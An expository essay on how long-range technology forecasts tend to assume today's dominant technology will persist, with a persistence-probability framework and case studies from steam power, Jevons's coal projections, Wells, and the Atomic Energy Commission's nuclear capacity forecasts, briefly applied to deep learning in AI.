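# How long-range technology forecasts get stuck on the technology that dominates when they are made

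## What it means for a forecast to depend on a technology

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines and methods people will have, when they will have them, and how well they will work. Governments use it to decide what research to fund, and companies use it to decide what to build. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it grew into a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily.

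People who forecast decades ahead often assume that the leading technology of their own day will still dominate at the end of the period. Forecasts built on steam, atomic power and expert systems (programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists) may contain this error, and so may forecasts about artificial intelligence. Nearly all work in AI now uses deep learning, and many people who predict AI's progress and dangers have deep learning in mind, perhaps rightly. Whether a forecast is weakened if its technology goes out of use depends on what the forecaster claimed, and most forecasts contain several claims.

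### The four parts of a forecast

A complete technology forecast specifies a job, a level of performance, a device that does the job, and a date, and it can be wrong about one of these and right about the others. The definition that the National Research Council adapted from the forecaster Joseph Martino includes all four, since it covers the timing and performance of "a machine, material, technique, or process serving some useful purpose".

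On June 8, 1959, the US Navy submarine Barbero fired a Regulus guided missile carrying 3,000 letters. It landed about 22 minutes later at a naval station in Florida, more than 100 miles away. Arthur Summerfield, then head of the US postal service, concluded that guided missiles would carry mail from New York to California, England, India or Australia within hours "before man reaches the moon" (quoted in USPS's *Faster than express*, 2024). In this forecast, the job is getting a letter across an ocean, the performance is delivery within hours, the device is a guided missile, and the deadline is the first moon landing, which happened in July 1969.

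Missile mail failed because the missile could not carry enough mail to pay its way, according to USPS, and the Post Office never repeated the test. Anyone with a telephone can now send a letter from New York to India in seconds. Summerfield correctly predicted fast long-distance mail, and even underestimated its speed, but he was wrong to expect missiles to deliver it. He also expected it too soon, since e-mail reached the general public only in the 1990s.

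That verdict depends on how we describe the job. If the job is to move a sheet of paper, the forecast failed on every count, because an airmail letter to India still takes days. If the job is to get any written message across, Summerfield predicted something that already existed, since telegraph cables under the Atlantic were doing it in the 1860s. Anyone scoring an old forecast or writing a new one has to define the job first, and may be tempted to pick the definition that flatters the forecaster.

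A *function-level forecast* predicts what people will be able to do, how well and by when, whatever device does it. A *mechanism-level forecast* names the technology that will do the job, or depends on that technology's particular features. Economists who study innovation make much the same distinction. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, trace it to economists of the 1960s, who argued that anyone studying economic change had to understand a technology's inner workings as well as its performance. In 1984 Saviotti and Metcalfe named the inner workings "technical characteristics" and the performance "service characteristics".

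Many mechanism-level forecasts depend on a technology they don't name, which makes the dependence easy to miss. Suppose an engineer in the 1940s had estimated how often a computer with a million switches would break down. The estimate would have seemed to apply to computers in general, but its failure rate would have come from the vacuum tubes then used as switches, so it would have lost its basis once transistors replaced them.

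Naming the wrong device matters more to some users of a forecast than to others. The National Research Council argues that a forecast is better judged by whether it leads to better decisions than by whether it is accurate. By that test, Summerfield's prediction would have helped a postal planner who concluded from it only that written messages would soon travel much faster, but it would have led to heavy losses for one who bought launch pads.

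### Dominant technologies and paradigms

A *dominant technology* is the one that does most of a job when the forecast is made, or that most experts expect will soon do most of it. A *paradigm* is a shared basic approach to a class of technical problems, and a *paradigm change* occurs when one basic approach replaces another for the same job. People use "paradigm" loosely, and the word has two academic sources.

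In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) defined a scientific revolution as an episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces all or part of an older one. Between revolutions, researchers do what he called normal science. They hold their theories, instruments and standards fixed and use them to solve puzzles. They ignore results that do not fit, or explain them away, until enough pile up to cause a crisis. The philosopher Margaret Masterman complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates a broad sense, the whole set of commitments a scientific community shares, from a narrow one, the model solutions its members imitate. Scholars still dispute whether any revolution has been Kuhnian in the strict sense, according to the same encyclopedia's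 *Scientific Revolutions*. Either way, Kuhn's observation that commitment to the paradigm makes normal science productive matters for forecasting. If he is right, the people who know a technology best, whom forecasters consult, have also had the most practice in not questioning it.

The other source is the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi, who applied Kuhn's idea to engineering in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). A later restatement by Dosi and Nelson, *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (2009), describes a technological paradigm as a body of working practice, the understanding that practitioners share and, often, a common idea of what the product should look like. The paradigm channels improvement along a "trajectory", a fairly steady direction of advance. Dosi and Nelson call any advance along the trajectory "normal" progress,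 however large or fast, and reserve "radical innovation" for changes of paradigm. Rapid progress therefore does not show whether a paradigm is about to change. When the paradigm does change, the quantities that engineers care about change too. Designers of valve electronics worried about heat loss and the quality of the vacuum, but with solid-state components heat mattered relatively less and miniaturization mattered far more.

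Trajectories are what make long-range forecasting tempting. In many industries costs fall along a learning curve, which Dosi and Nelson write as

p = αX^β

where p is the cost of one unit, X is the total number of units made so far, and α and β are constants (β is negative when costs fall). A forecaster can fit the two constants to past data and read off the cost at any future level of production. But the constants belong to a particular technology. To extend the curve for thirty years is to make a mechanism-level forecast, because it assumes that people will go on making that product in growing numbers. A curve for the job as a whole is a different object. The long-run improvement in computing, for example, ran through several families of devices and changed its course as one gave way to the next. Dosi and Nelson grant that a trajectory extended forward greatly reduces engineers' uncertainty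 about what is coming. They deny that it gives an unbiased estimate of the time and cost of getting there.

The present technology also looks safer than it is because of how engineers learn. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, describe "local" learning as a widely acknowledged property of innovation, meaning that engineers look for new techniques close to the ones they already use. Most experiments and data therefore concern the dominant technology. Forecasters have less evidence about its rivals, and can easily mistake that lack of evidence for poor performance.

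### Why the level matters

Kuhn noticed that the same event can be a revolution for one group and routine for another. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, astronomers could simply add them to what they knew, but Kuhn held that for physicists working on radiation, the discovery "violated one paradigm as it created another". The same is true of changes in technologies, because technologies consist of parts within parts. Murmann and Frenken describe products as nested hierarchies of systems, subsystems and components, in which designers may settle one level for decades while another changes rapidly. For example, a car maker can replace the fuel system, or even the whole combustion engine, without replacing the rest of the car.

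Today's AI has at least four such levels. The broadest is the *neural network*, a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths adjust to data. *Deep learning*, the dominant approach to AI since the early 2010s, means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It includes particular network designs such as the *transformer*, which dates from 2017. A *large language model* (LLM) is a deep learning system that developers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. Nearly all leading LLMs are transformers, but these last two levels don't nest strictly, because a language model can use another design and transformers also process images and sound.

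So whether the paradigm has changed depends on which technology a person's work or forecast relied on. When translation software moved from older network designs to transformers, researchers who had built careers on the older designs had to start again, but anyone whose forecast mentioned only deep learning did not need to revise it. The table sets out four possible future changes.

| What takes over the job | Neural networks replaced? | Deep learning replaced? | Transformers replaced? | LLMs replaced? |
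|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with a new network design | No | No | Yes | No |
| Transformers that learn from video and physical trial and error, not from text | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brain-like networks without many layers, learning from little data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programs with no neural network in them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two people can look at the first row, agree on all the facts, and still disagree about whether the paradigm has changed. If deep learning is still doing a job in 2050, then so are neural networks, so neural networks are at least as likely to last as deep learning. Likewise, deep learning is at least as likely to last as transformers or language models. A forecast that relies only on a wide level is therefore safer than one that relies on a narrow level, and a forecaster who says "the current paradigm" without naming the level leaves out the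 information the reader most needs.

### The equation

The *persistence probability* is the chance that the present technology is still the one doing the job at the forecast date. It enters any forecast through a standard rule of probability:

P(claim) = P(claim if the technology persists) × P(it persists) + P(claim if it is replaced) × P(it is replaced)

Either the technology persists or something replaces it, so the two probabilities add up to 1. *Bias toward the dominant technology* means giving the present technology a greater chance of still doing the job than the evidence supports. Typically, the forecaster assumes, without saying so, that this chance is close to 1. The second half of the equation then contributes almost nothing, and the forecast covers only the future in which the technology persists, though it is presented as covering every possible future.

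A little algebra shows when this does harm:

P(claim) = P(claim if it persists) − P(it is replaced) × [P(claim if it persists) − P(claim if it is replaced)]

The size of the error depends on the difference inside the brackets. If the claim is about equally likely whether or not the technology persists, as with a well-made function-level forecast, the difference is close to zero, and even a large error about persistence has little effect on the forecast. If the claim names the device, it cannot come true once something has replaced that device, so its probability cannot exceed the probability that the device persists. Between these extremes, the correction can go in either direction, because a replacement may make the claim more or less likely.

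Equations of this form are already used in the study of catastrophic risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out that the probability an expert calculates is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. They split the true probability into the case where the argument holds and the case where it does not, and they count a field's "specific research paradigms" among the things that can turn out to be inadequate. In their example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, and allowing for a hidden flaw raises it to about one in a million. They were concerned with very small probabilities, which an allowance for error nearly always raises, but they note that it lowers very high estimates.

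An estimate of what will happen if the present technology continues is an honest part of a forecast. The error occurs when a reader, or the forecaster a few pages later, forgets that condition and treats the estimate as a prediction of what will happen.

### Two forms of the bias, and its opposite

Sometimes the forecaster projects the technology that already does most of the work. It has a long record, with known costs and known faults, and the only doubt is whether it will last. In other cases the forecaster projects the newest success, which everyone expects to take over soon. That is a riskier bet, because the newcomer has to win the job before it can keep it:

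P(it does the job at the date) = P(it takes over) × P(it is still there at the date, if it took over)

Missile mail fails the first condition, that the technology be dominant when the forecast is made. In 1959 aircraft carried letters between continents every day, while missile mail had been demonstrated once. Strictly, it counts as a dominant technology only if most experts of the time shared Summerfield's expectation, and neither USPS nor Smithsonian magazine's *Mail Delivery By Rocket Never Took Off* reports that they did.

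The opposite error is the *premature replacement forecast*, in which the forecaster expects a dominant technology to lose its place sooner than it does, and so sets the persistence probability in the equation too low. This error overlaps with the bias, because anyone who overrates the newest success is usually underrating whatever does the job now. Summerfield, for example, overrated missiles and underrated the aeroplane. Expecting upheaval everywhere therefore doesn't cure the bias. The right persistence probability depends on the technology, the job and the date, and may be close to 1 for a well-established technology over a short period.

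### When a wrong forecast is evidence of the bias

A failed prediction is, by itself, weak evidence that the forecaster was stuck on the dominant technology. A forecaster who gives each of several predictions an 80 percent chance should be wrong about one in five of them. A forecast can also fail while its technology remains dominant, because demand was weaker than expected or the engineering took longer. Dosi and Nelson cite a series of studies that found systematic errors of this sort, about the cost of research and about future demand and profits. In the equation, these are mistakes about what happens if the technology persists.

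Some predictions were closer to publicity than to forecasts. All 3,000 letters on the Regulus missile were copies of one letter from Summerfield to President Eisenhower and other dignitaries. The postal historian Nancy Pope, cited in Smithsonian magazine, points out that unlike a secret test, a missile carrying mail let the Navy show off the weapon's accuracy in public. We don't know how likely Summerfield privately thought his prediction was.

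Showing the bias in a particular case requires evidence that the forecaster treated the technology as nearly certain to last, and that information available at the time should have lowered that confidence. If the forecast failed, it also requires evidence that it failed because the technology was replaced. A forecaster who never considered a replacement made the same mistake even if, by luck, none arrived and the forecast succeeded.

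## Steam: using the best engine of the day for every future purpose

For most of the nineteenth century, steam engines were the most powerful engines available. Forecasters at the time often correctly predicted what people would later want, such as flight, fast travel and machines for heavy labour, but they assumed steam would power them. A forecast made this way can be right about the function and wrong about the mechanism, because the forecaster assumes that the best engine of the day will serve every future purpose.

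### Steam in the air, 1791 to 1843

The English physician Erasmus Darwin, grandfather of Charles, published *The Botanic Garden* in 1791, when James Watt's improved engines were already draining mines and grinding corn. The poem was popular at first, according to Bishop's *Plants, Sex, and Poetry with Erasmus Darwin*. In it, Darwin promised that steam would soon "Drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car" and carry a "flying-chariot through the fields of air". The canto's opening summary, in the Poetry Foundation's *The Economy of Vegetation*, goes straight from the jobs steam already did (pumps, bellows and corn-mills) to the ones Darwin imagined for it (barges, waggons and flying-chariots).

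Steam did achieve two of the three things Darwin predicted. In 1803 the steamboat Charlotte Dundas towed two loaded barges along a Scottish canal, and a year later Richard Trevithick's locomotive hauled ten tons of iron along a Welsh tramway. Powered aeroplane flight came only in 1903, when the Wright brothers flew with a petrol engine. The journal Nature nevertheless credited Darwin in 1910 with having foretold aerial navigation, as the bookseller Ptak records. That is fair if it means he predicted that people would fly, but generous if it includes his prediction that steam would carry them.

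Darwin's famous verse, quoted alone, makes him seem more certain than he was, because his footnotes are more careful. In one he reasoned that balloons could not support heavy loads, so convenient flight would probably need steam or "some other explosive material", which he thought might well be discovered within another half-century. In another he suggested that cheap gunpowder might in time drive machinery and "supersede the use of steam". A petrol engine works by burning fuel explosively inside a cylinder, so the footnotes were closer to the truth than the verse, although his estimate of a half-century was some sixty years too short.

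The English engineer William Samuel Henson put money into steam-powered flight. In 1842 he patented an "Aerial Steam Carriage", and the next year its promoters brought a bill before Parliament to incorporate an Aerial Transit Company. His design had many features of later aeroplanes, including fixed wings (150 feet across), a separate tail, propellers and a cabin, but he lacked an engine with enough power for its weight.

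In level flight the wings must hold up the machine's weight, W, while the propellers overcome its drag. The power needed, P, is drag multiplied by speed, v, which gives

P/W = v ÷ (L/D)

where L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. A heavier engine raises W, and so raises the power that the same engine has to deliver. Henson planned on 25 to 30 horsepower for a machine of about 3,000 pounds, so each horsepower had to carry 100 to 120 pounds. In the Wrights' aeroplane of 1903, with its pilot aboard, each horsepower carried about 62. Henson's design could have flown only at a much lower speed or with much less drag, and he knew less about wings and propellers than the Wrights did.

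Steam engines were heavy partly because they needed a boiler and water. Sir George Cayley, who worked out the basic principles of the fixed-wing aeroplane, had estimated the load in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809). His small flying engine would weigh 90 to 100 pounds, plus 25 pounds of burning cinders, and would need 6 pounds of coal and 32 pounds of water for each hour aloft. On those figures, which Cayley offered only as "a rude approximation to truth", three hours' coal and water would weigh more than the engine. One nineteenth-century experimenter got a steam engine with wings off the ground, but he left the boiler on a blacksmith's forge and piped the steam to the engine. Henson and his colleague John Stringfellow built a steam-driven model with 20-foot wings, but it could not stay in the air, and the company failed.

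Henson's failure is weaker evidence of bias toward the dominant technology than it looks. He meant to fly within a few years, and no practical internal combustion engine went on sale until 1860, so he was right that steam would still be the best engine available. But he overrated what it could do. Steam flight did eventually prove possible. Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam aeroplane for more than half a mile in 1896, and the Besler brothers flew a piloted steam biplane in 1933, long after petrol engines had become standard in aircraft. Someone in 1842 forecasting flight in 1900 had less excuse for naming only steam, since Cayley had pointed out in 1809 that engines driven by the sudden burning of powders or fluids could be light and so might suit flying machines.

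### A steam-driven England in 2126

In *The Mummy!* (1827), Jane Loudon imagined an England three centuries later in which steam did much of the work. A steward offers to start the "patent steam-mowing apparatus" on the hay. Steam cannons fire balls containing mail from town to town, into nets of woven wire. A hollow wooden ball flies ahead of each one, whistling to warn people out of the way. An "automaton steam surgeon" bandages two wounded prisoners. Eden (2023), in *Book Review*, also highlights a steam machine that roasts, grinds and pours coffee in five minutes.

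Machines did take over farm work, and steam powered some of it within Loudon's lifetime. In 1858, the year she died, John Fowler's steam plough could plough five acres a day at nine shillings an acre. *Plowing Machines Mrs Loudon*, a notice in an American magazine, remarked on the coincidence. In the twentieth century, tractors with internal combustion engines replaced steam in the fields. A forecast of steam farming would therefore have been good for 1860 but looks very poor for 2126. Long-distance messages also became much faster, as Loudon expected, but postal services did not use cannon to send them.

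Her telegraph shows how a writer can have a rival technology available, in this case electricity, and still not use it to send messages. Her characters learn of a battle from a signalling machine on a hill, the best system of 1827, and can no longer read it at nightfall. Yet the same household owns an electrical machine that draws rain from passing clouds, and the family tutor has a battery with which he hopes to revive the dead. Francis Ronalds had offered the British Admiralty a working electric telegraph in 1816, but it had turned him down.

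Loudon did replace the steam engine's source of heat, but she kept the steam. In passages that Eden quotes, London has abolished coal and wood fires, its air is clean, and coal survives as a specimen in collectors' cabinets. The book is evidence of which machine came most readily to an inventive mind in 1827, but it is a comedy, so we can't infer from it what she expected to happen. Its clockwork barrister, for example, is a joke about lawyers, and pleads in French because someone has put the brief in the wrong hole.

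### Jevons and the coal supply

In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could keep an industrial lead that rested on cheap coal, and he examined the possible replacements for coal before he answered.

A blog post that borrows the book's title, *The Coal Question* (2012), gives the basic arithmetic. Britain had about 85 billion tons of recoverable coal and used about 85 million tons a year, enough for a thousand years at a constant rate. But use had been growing by about 3.5 percent a year. If use starts at C and grows at a rate g, the total after T years is

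C × [(1 + g)^T − 1] ÷ g

With g at 0.035, that total reaches a thousand times C after about 104 years.

Jevons also drew up a table that projected coal output from 1861 onward, assuming growth of 3.5 percent a year. He used "consumption" to mean all the coal raised from British mines, including exports. The figures below are in millions of tons.

| Year | Jevons's table | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
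| 1861 | 84 | 84 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1961 | 2,607 | about 190 |

British consumption in 1961, without exports, was also about 190 million tons, some 7 percent of the 2,607 million in the table. Jevons used that figure to show that growth at the old rate had to stop, because no one could mine so much coal at a bearable cost. In the preface to his second edition, he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and warned that fuel would become expensive, though never "positively wanting". Two Royal Commissions, appointed in 1866 and 1901, nevertheless treated the table as his prediction, and his argument lost credibility when output fell short of the table's figures.

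The switch from coal to other energy sources explains little of the gap between Jevons's table and actual output. In 1901, when coal had hardly any rival in Britain, output was already 112 million tons below the table's figure, and around 1960 coal still supplied about three-quarters of the country's energy. Even if oil and every other source are counted as coal, the total comes to roughly a tenth of the table's 2,607 million tons. Jevons was close to right that coal would persist over the hundred years, but he was wrong to assume a constant growth rate. Forecasters of energy demand made the same assumption again in the twentieth century.

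He rejected each substitute for a different reason. A calm spell would halt factories that ran on wind. Water power needs suitable rivers, and tidal works would be costly and liable to silt up. To replace coal with wood, Britain would have needed forests about two and a half times its own area. Electricity could only transmit power produced by other means. He thought petroleum was scarcer and less certain than coal, and since artificial petroleum had to be distilled from coal, burning more of it would use up the coal faster.

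Most of this was sound in 1865, but Jevons badly misjudged petroleum. His error fits the pattern of local learning that Cimoli and Dosi describe. Geologists had surveyed Britain's coalfields for decades, whereas the American oil industry was six years old, so he was comparing a fuel whose reserves he could look up with one whose reserves nobody knew.

Jevons's argument about efficiency was stronger. He argued that better engines would make power cheaper, that people would find more uses for it, and that total coal consumption would rise, though many of his contemporaries hoped such engines would save coal. He reported that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and that their total coal use had grown tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Economists now call this the rebound effect. They generally accept that it exists but disagree about how often it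 is large enough to cancel the saving altogether. *Quotes, data and comments* reproduces a passage in which Jevons adds that an efficient engine costs more to buy and maintain, so the choice is "one of capital against current expenditure".

Jevons also granted that people might one day collect sunbeams or detect some source of energy then unknown, but he argued that such a discovery would itself destroy Britain's advantage. If he was right, Britain was about as likely to lose its lead whether or not coal remained the main fuel, so a mistake about coal's future would do little to weaken his main conclusion. Britain did lose its lead, and the United States overtook it in coal output around 1900, though the reasons for Britain's relative decline go well beyond the price of fuel.

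### What Wells saw and missed

The novelist H. G. Wells did not expect steam to dominate transport in the next century. When he published *Anticipations* in 1901, railways carried most of Britain's long-distance traffic, and motor cars were rare and unreliable. Wells regarded the railway's form as partly an accident, because engineers had put a pumping engine on wheels and set it on tracks sized for horse-drawn carts. Travellers wanted to leave when they liked and go from door to door, which trains could not offer. He predicted, largely correctly, that lorries, private cars and motor coaches would take much of the railway's traffic, on roads built specially for them, and leave it the heavy goods.

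In the same book Wells wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. The Royal Navy launched its first submarine the year the book came out, and in September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in one morning. Wells thought an aeroplane would probably make a successful flight before 1950, but doubted that flying would ever change transport much. The Wrights flew in 1903, and regular passenger services began in 1919. His forecast about war was more accurate, because he expected control of the air to be decisive.

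Wells avoided the bias when he wrote about trains but showed it when he wrote about warships in the same book. To forecast cars, he started from what travellers wanted and asked which of the train's limits were permanent. When he considered submarines, he seems to have assumed that the faults of existing boats were permanent, which left the surface fleet without a rival in his forecast.

### Popper's argument that no one can predict an invention

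The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think such mistakes are unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, that no one can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, and that no one can therefore predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second claim. If we could work out today what we will discover only tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. Popper held that this applies to any predictor, including a calculating machine, which cannot predict its own future results. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the man realizes that he has invented it by describing its rim, spokes and hub.

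The argument rules out describing an unknown device in advance, but not estimating the probability that one will appear. In 1842, someone could have estimated the probability that something other than steam would power most flying machines in 1920, without describing the replacement. Darwin came close to doing this in 1791, when he allowed that another explosive material might be found and guessed how long that would take. Popper did not claim to have ruled out every social prediction. He accepted, for example, that economists can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

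Several of the technologies that beat steam and its companions were already known. Cayley had written about internal combustion engines, Ronalds had built an electric telegraph, and Jevons had written a section on petroleum. The forecasters could have named these rivals without inventing anything. The hard part was judging how much weight to give a crude rival, and Popper's argument does not apply to that judgment.

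Not knowing what will replace steam makes it harder to predict the effects of a replacement than to estimate whether one will happen. A forecaster may give steam a 40 percent chance of being replaced in a particular job and still be unable to tell what the world would be like afterward. Jevons partly got around this by asking what any new source of energy would have in common with the others, and he answered that foreigners could use it too. But nobody could have deduced that navies would come to depend on oil from the Persian Gulf just from the idea of "some engine better than steam".

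## Atomic power: extending the favourite's curve and holding its rivals flat

In 1967 nuclear reactors made up a little over 1 percent of US generating capacity. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, expected them to make up nearly 30 percent by 1980. Unlike steam in the nineteenth century, nuclear power did not yet dominate its main use, but the AEC expected that it would. A forecaster in that position can easily extend a few years of rapid growth for decades and assume that competing technologies will stay roughly as they are.

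### Promises made before there was a record

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the AEC, told a dinner of science writers in New York that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Builders had broken ground on the first American commercial reactor, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, only ten days earlier. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* compares the idea to internet service, in which customers pay a low fixed monthly fee and use as much as they wish. On that reading, Strauss meant that fuel would cost almost nothing, not that power would be free. His speech listed hopes for the next generation, including longer lives and an end to famine, and historians still disagree about whether he had in mind fission or fusion, which the AEC was then working on in secret. American papers at a conference in Geneva the next year gave a more cautious forecast, that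 nuclear electricity would cost a little over one cent per kilowatt-hour.

Enthusiasts also proposed reactors for jobs that did not suit them. Between 1946 and 1961 the US government spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The Air Force flew a converted bomber with a working reactor on board, but the reactor never drove the engines. Shielding for the crew weighed too much, just as boilers and water had for Henson, and President Kennedy cancelled the programme. In the late 1950s Ford exhibited a scale model of the Nucleon, a car with a small reactor in the back that would supposedly run 5,000 miles between refuellings. The design assumed that someone would invent a reactor small enough. Reactors did suit submarines, which can carry the weight and need an engine that runs without air.

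### Four forecasts for 1980

The AEC's forecasts of electricity supply matter more than these curiosities because utilities and governments planned around them. The table gives four successive forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980, as the magazine *Resources* reported them at the end of 1967. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large reactor. The capacity at the time of each forecast comes from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, and the actual 1980 capacity, 51.8 GW, comes from its *Monthly Energy Review* (2018).

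| Forecast made in | Capacity that year (GW) | Forecast for 1980 (GW) | Error at the middle of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.7 | 40 | 23 percent too low |
| 1964 | 0.8 | 60 to 90 | 45 percent too high |
| 1966 | 1.7 | 80 to 110 | 83 percent too high |
| 1967 | 2.7 | 120 to 170 (most likely 150) | 190 percent too high |

Every revision made the forecast worse, judged by the middle of each range. (The bottom of the 1964 range, 60 GW, was slightly closer to the outcome than the 40 GW forecast in 1962.) None of the three ranges included the outcome. Forecasts normally improve as their date approaches, because forecasters have more evidence and there is less time for surprises, but the AEC's new evidence each year was mostly about orders. Utilities announced about 5.5 GW of new nuclear plants in all of 1965 and more than 17 GW in the first nine months of 1966, about half of all the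 steam-driven capacity they were planning. The AEC raised its forecast as the orders came in, and Resources noted that the top of each old range tended to become the bottom of the next.

To get from 2.7 GW in 1967 to 150 GW in 1980, capacity had to grow by about 36 percent a year:

2.7 × 1.362^13 ≈ 150

At that rate, capacity would have reached 43.6 GW after nine years, and the actual figure for 1976 was 43.8 GW. The AEC did not necessarily assume a constant rate, so the match is partly luck. Still, anyone who checked the forecast against working reactors in 1976 would have found it almost exactly on course. Over the next four years capacity rose by 18 percent, when on the curve it would have more than tripled.

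Reactor orders showed the decline earlier than capacity figures did. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, counted 33 reactor orders, net of cancellations, in 1972 and 22 in 1974. In 1975 and 1976 utilities cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered. But reactors took so long to build that plants ordered during the boom were still opening after it ended, which made the capacity figures look healthy.

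Orders could also mislead in the other direction. In October 1967, utilities were running, building or planning 58 GW of nuclear plants, more than the country had in operation thirteen years later. Buck (1983) wrote in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* that the industry soon exceeded even the AEC's revised projections. The evidence given was the 232 GW in operation, under construction or on order at the end of 1974, but only about 32 GW of that was in operation.

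### What people knew in 1967

Some of the evidence against the forecast was public when the AEC made it. Resources reported that General Electric, one of the two main reactor makers, had conceded in its annual report in early 1967 that the contracts it signed to win customers for nuclear power were still hurting its earnings. People in the industry had suspected for some time that the makers were quoting prices below cost.

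The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, chose reactors in 1966 because it estimated that they would generate power for 2.40 mills (0.24 cents) per kilowatt-hour, against 2.90 mills for coal. A year later it raised its estimate for nuclear power by 15 percent, called the comparison with coal "about a standoff", and ordered one plant of each kind at the same time. The magazine concluded that nuclear power's future might be less certain than two years of orders suggested.

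The doubters were sometimes wrong as well. The same article reported a Soviet official's statement that the USSR would build no more nuclear stations because they could not compete with conventional ones, but Soviet construction went ahead through the 1970s. The AEC therefore had no reason to predict failure, but it had good reason to widen its forecast range. Instead, it narrowed the range from 20 percent either side of the middle in 1964 to about 17 percent in 1967.

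The AEC also had a motive to make its forecasts high. According to *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), it designed its 1962 forecast to sell nuclear plants, and its forecasters used their own judgment to set a growing nuclear share of the market. Some of what looks like bias may therefore have been publicity, as with Summerfield's missile mail.

### Why the reactors did not arrive

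Utilities built more generating capacity than the AEC's forecast for 1980 assumed, but much less of it was nuclear. The AEC expected its 150 GW of nuclear power to be close to 30 percent of national capacity, which implies a total of a little over 500 GW. The country already had about 575 GW at the start of 1979, based on the 9 percent share that Congress's auditing office gave for nuclear power (GAO, 1979).

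The boom began with prices that the manufacturers could not sustain. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $132 per kilowatt and without a subsidy, when coal plants cost $110 to $160. Including two earlier subsidized plants, manufacturers had sold 13 on such fixed-price, or "turnkey", terms by mid-1966. Montgomery and Quirk collected estimates that General Electric and Westinghouse lost about $1.1 billion on plants for which customers paid about $1.25 billion, though they call these estimates educated guesses at best. Utilities bought most of the reactors of 1966 and 1967 on ordinary contracts, but they estimated the cost from the turnkey prices. The AEC therefore judged demand from orders by utilities that had underestimated the cost.

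Historians disagree about how deliberate the losses on the turnkey plants were. Pope, in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, describes the plants as loss leaders, which the makers knowingly sold at a loss to bring in further sales. Montgomery and Quirk think the makers accepted some loss to prove that large reactors worked, but point out that the worst cost increases came after the makers stopped offering turnkey contracts. Wages in nuclear construction, for instance, rose by about 30 percent a year from 1967. If Montgomery and Quirk are right, the manufacturers were surprised too, and had risked their own money on the same mistaken forecast.

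Construction costs then rose far beyond the estimates. Utilities expected reactors ordered in 1966 to cost $125 per kilowatt, but those finished by the start of 1977 had cost about $240. For reactors ordered in 1968, the estimate was $155 and the actual cost about $460. General inflation accounts for only part of this, since US prices rose by 69 percent between 1967 and 1976. Montgomery and Quirk blame the increases up to 1970 mainly on bottlenecks. Fifty orders in two years overwhelmed the suppliers of pressure vessels, the skilled workforce and the AEC's licensing staff, and the resulting rise in costs helped to end the boom.

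Utilities were also extending a second curve, which showed costs falling as plants got bigger. The reactors running in 1967 averaged about 175 megawatts, while the latest planned ones averaged about 900. The writer James Jasper, quoted in Invention & Technology, says that throughout the decade after 1962 no operating reactor was as large as the smallest then on order.

Regulation mattered more after 1970. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 12 months for utilities applying in 1966 to 38 months for those applying in 1970. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had to consider all the environmental effects of each reactor. New safety rules also forced builders to change half-finished plants. Objectors lengthened many hearings, but even uncontested hearings went from 9 months to 28. Pope adds that most studies have found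 the safety requirements largely justified. If so, the early estimates left out part of the real cost of a reactor.

Finally, growth in electricity demand slowed from more than 7 percent a year to about 4 percent in the 1970s. This hurt coal plants too, but reactors cost more and took longer to build, so utilities put them off first. In 1974 they delayed about 36 percent of the nuclear units under construction, mostly by choice. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 came too late to explain the collapse. Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

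None of these causes made it impossible for nuclear power to become the main source of electricity. France committed itself to a large reactor programme in 1973 and 1974, kept building, and eventually got more than 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. The AEC was therefore backing a technology with a real chance of becoming dominant. Its mistake was to publish ranges that covered only that outcome.

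### Assumption drag

The Atomic Energy Commission made its highest forecasts near the peak of the boom. In 1972 it estimated that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, a range that probably comes from its report *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972). The low estimate was about eight times the actual 97.9 GW, and the high one about fifteen times.

The AEC's forecast multiplied together two mistaken assumptions, that reactors would beat coal and that electricity use would go on doubling about every ten years until the end of the century. In 2000 all American power stations together had a capacity of roughly 810 GW, slightly less than the AEC's lowest figure for reactors alone. Even if nuclear power had made up half of that total, its capacity would have been only about 400 GW.

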